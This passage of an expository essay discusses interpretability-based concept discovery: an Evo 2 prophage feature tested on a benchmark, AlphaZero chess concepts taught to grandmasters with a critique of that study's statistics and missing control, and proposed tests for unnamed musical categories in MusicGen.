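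A feature can also do worse on new material than its published examples suggest. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, had reported a feature for prophages, viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA* (2026), a benchmark for finding prophages, tested this feature on a separate set of genomes. In some genomes it was active almost exactly where the prophages were, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. After some further processing, the feature scored an average of 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while a classifier based on the same model scored 0.680. The label was roughly right, but a biologist could not rely on the feature in every genome. MusicGen's features, each labelled from ten clips, may be just as inconsistent on new music.

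### Concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for concepts that human experts lack. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with a task and represent it as a direction in the network's activations.

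They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations. The researchers took the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, and along a worse one, z⁻. They then searched for a direction v with as few non-zero entries as possible such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

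Such a direction is at least as strong throughout the good plan as throughout the bad one, so it may represent what the plan is meant to achieve. For plans that prevent something, the researchers instead required the direction to be no stronger throughout the good plan than throughout the bad one. Other positions that met the same condition became the concept's examples, or prototypes.

Many directions found this way apply only to a single position or represent familiar ideas. To remove the single-position directions, Schut and colleagues chose as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's prototypes. They trained the student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. A student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved more slowly on the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.

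To remove familiar ideas, the researchers tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns of activation in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's own games:

novelty = error with human games − error with AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every number of patterns they used, which eliminated a further 27.1% and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

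The novelty score measures how unusual a concept is in the games people have played, not whether people know it. A plan that every textbook warns against would be rare in grandmasters' games and might look new. Schut and colleagues preferred the score because judging novelty from descriptions is subjective, and most new chess ideas resemble old ones when put into words.

They searched AlphaZero's late layers, where its own games produced more varied activations than human games did. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a compatible result for a different model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50 to 65% in the deeper layers. The later layers may contain concepts that people lack, or they may represent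 familiar concepts in a form that is harder to read.

In an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) amplified a concept's direction and found that AlphaZero's moves changed. Before any person tried to learn the concepts, there was therefore some evidence that they affected the model's play.

### Teaching four grandmasters

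Four grandmasters, each a current or former world champion in some form of chess, took part in the teaching study. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. The researchers assigned puzzles to the first and last stages at random and never told the grandmasters which concept a puzzle illustrated. A solution counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's.

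| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the sample is small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least 8 rises in 10 changes would occur about 5% of the time. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, but their standard error of 0.12 is too small and overstates the evidence against luck. The changes were whole numbers of puzzles, and any 13 whole numbers with this average and this mix of rises, ties and falls have a standard error of at least 0.3. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

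A larger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group, while the student network had a comparison with random positions. The grandmasters may have learned the particular concepts, or they may have noticed from the solutions that AlphaZero tends to play quiet, counterintuitive moves and started looking for them everywhere. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this second possibility but consider it less likely with top players, who routinely look for such moves. But these players initially found only a quarter of AlphaZero's moves, so a general hint could still have helped them a lot.

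As a control, each of the same four grandmasters could have studied prototypes for two concepts and an equal number of random positions from AlphaZero's games, then solved new puzzles for those two concepts and for two they had not studied. A larger gain on the studied concepts would have been evidence that the concepts themselves were teachable. The study made no such comparison, so Hewitt and colleagues overstate its result when they cite it as showing that grandmasters successfully learned new concepts. The 2023 version of the paper also describes a concept that one grandmaster failed to learn.

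One of the concepts shows how hard it can be to say what people have learned. In one puzzle, White uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakens Black's king, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster would have put it immediately. The weakness later lets White give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still stand better. In another puzzle for the same concept, White sacrifices a pawn in front of its own king. Schut and colleagues say it is not immediately clear what the two plans have in common. Even so, a grandmaster's score on this concept rose from 0 to 2 out of 4. If the improvement was real, an expert can begin to use a category before anyone can define it, as the galant composers did with their stock phrases.

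The scores also measure agreement with AlphaZero rather than success in play. AlphaZero is a strong enough player to make agreement a reasonable proxy, but researchers could still check whether the grandmasters' new moves led to better results, because the result of a chess game does not depend on AlphaZero's evaluation.

### Evidence for a new musical category

Music has neither winning moves nor laboratory measurements of its categories, but researchers can still test predictions on unseen repertoire. Lin and Xia did this for familiar chords by testing their rings on Chinese pop songs, and researchers ran a similar test of the raga networks on the Saraga collection. In both tests, the outcome to be predicted was an expert label.

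An unnamed category has no expert labels to predict, so researchers have to test it against another outcome. Suppose a feature seems to detect an ornament that Carnatic musicians have no word for. Researchers could test whether it helps predict the singer's next note, given the raga and the notes so far. The test recordings should come from singers and teachers who were not in the original collection. If the feature no longer improved the predictions, it had probably picked up one school's habit or one studio's sound. If it still improved them, the ornament would carry information about the melody that the existing categories miss.

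Listening experiments can show whether people hear the category. Singh and colleagues ran one on steering in MusicGen, but only with the features that steered best. Their labelling study also let participants write their own labels. If several people independently gave the same label to an unnamed feature, that would be good evidence that they heard the same pattern.

An odd-one-out test would not require describing the feature in words. Participants would hear three clips with the same raga, singer and speed, two of which strongly activate the feature, and choose the one that does not belong. By guessing, they would be right a third of the time. Doing better than that would show that people can hear the difference, but not that it matters to musicians.

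Performers' corrections are closer to a laboratory measurement. Arom used them to study scales, and researchers could also use them to test a proposed melodic category. They would prepare phrases that follow every textbook rule, alter some of them to break the proposed pattern, and ask experienced teachers who know nothing about the model to correct whatever sounds wrong. If the teachers repaired the altered phrases in the predicted way and left the others alone, they would be following the distinction without having a name for it.

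Such corrections differ from laboratory measurements in that a category of musical practice exists partly because musicians act on it, while an enzyme binds a sugar whatever biologists believe. The performers' judgement is therefore direct evidence about such categories, but it is less relevant to claims about acoustics or history. If a feature sorted recordings by the wood of the instrument, for example, an instrument maker could confirm this even if no player could hear it.

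Researchers could also test a discovered category by teaching it. Altun and Egermann's students became better at recognising Hicaz after a one-hour class, so a similar class could use a feature's clips to teach a category that has no name. A control group would study the same number of clips from the same genre, chosen without regard to the feature. Both groups would then sort new recordings from musicians they had not heard before.

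Using a category to make music is harder than sorting recordings by it, so the researchers could also ask students to improvise with the category. Other musicians should judge the results instead of the model, because scoring by the model would reward agreement with it, as scoring against AlphaZero's solutions did. The researchers could return a few months later to see whether the students still used the category when they rehearsed together.
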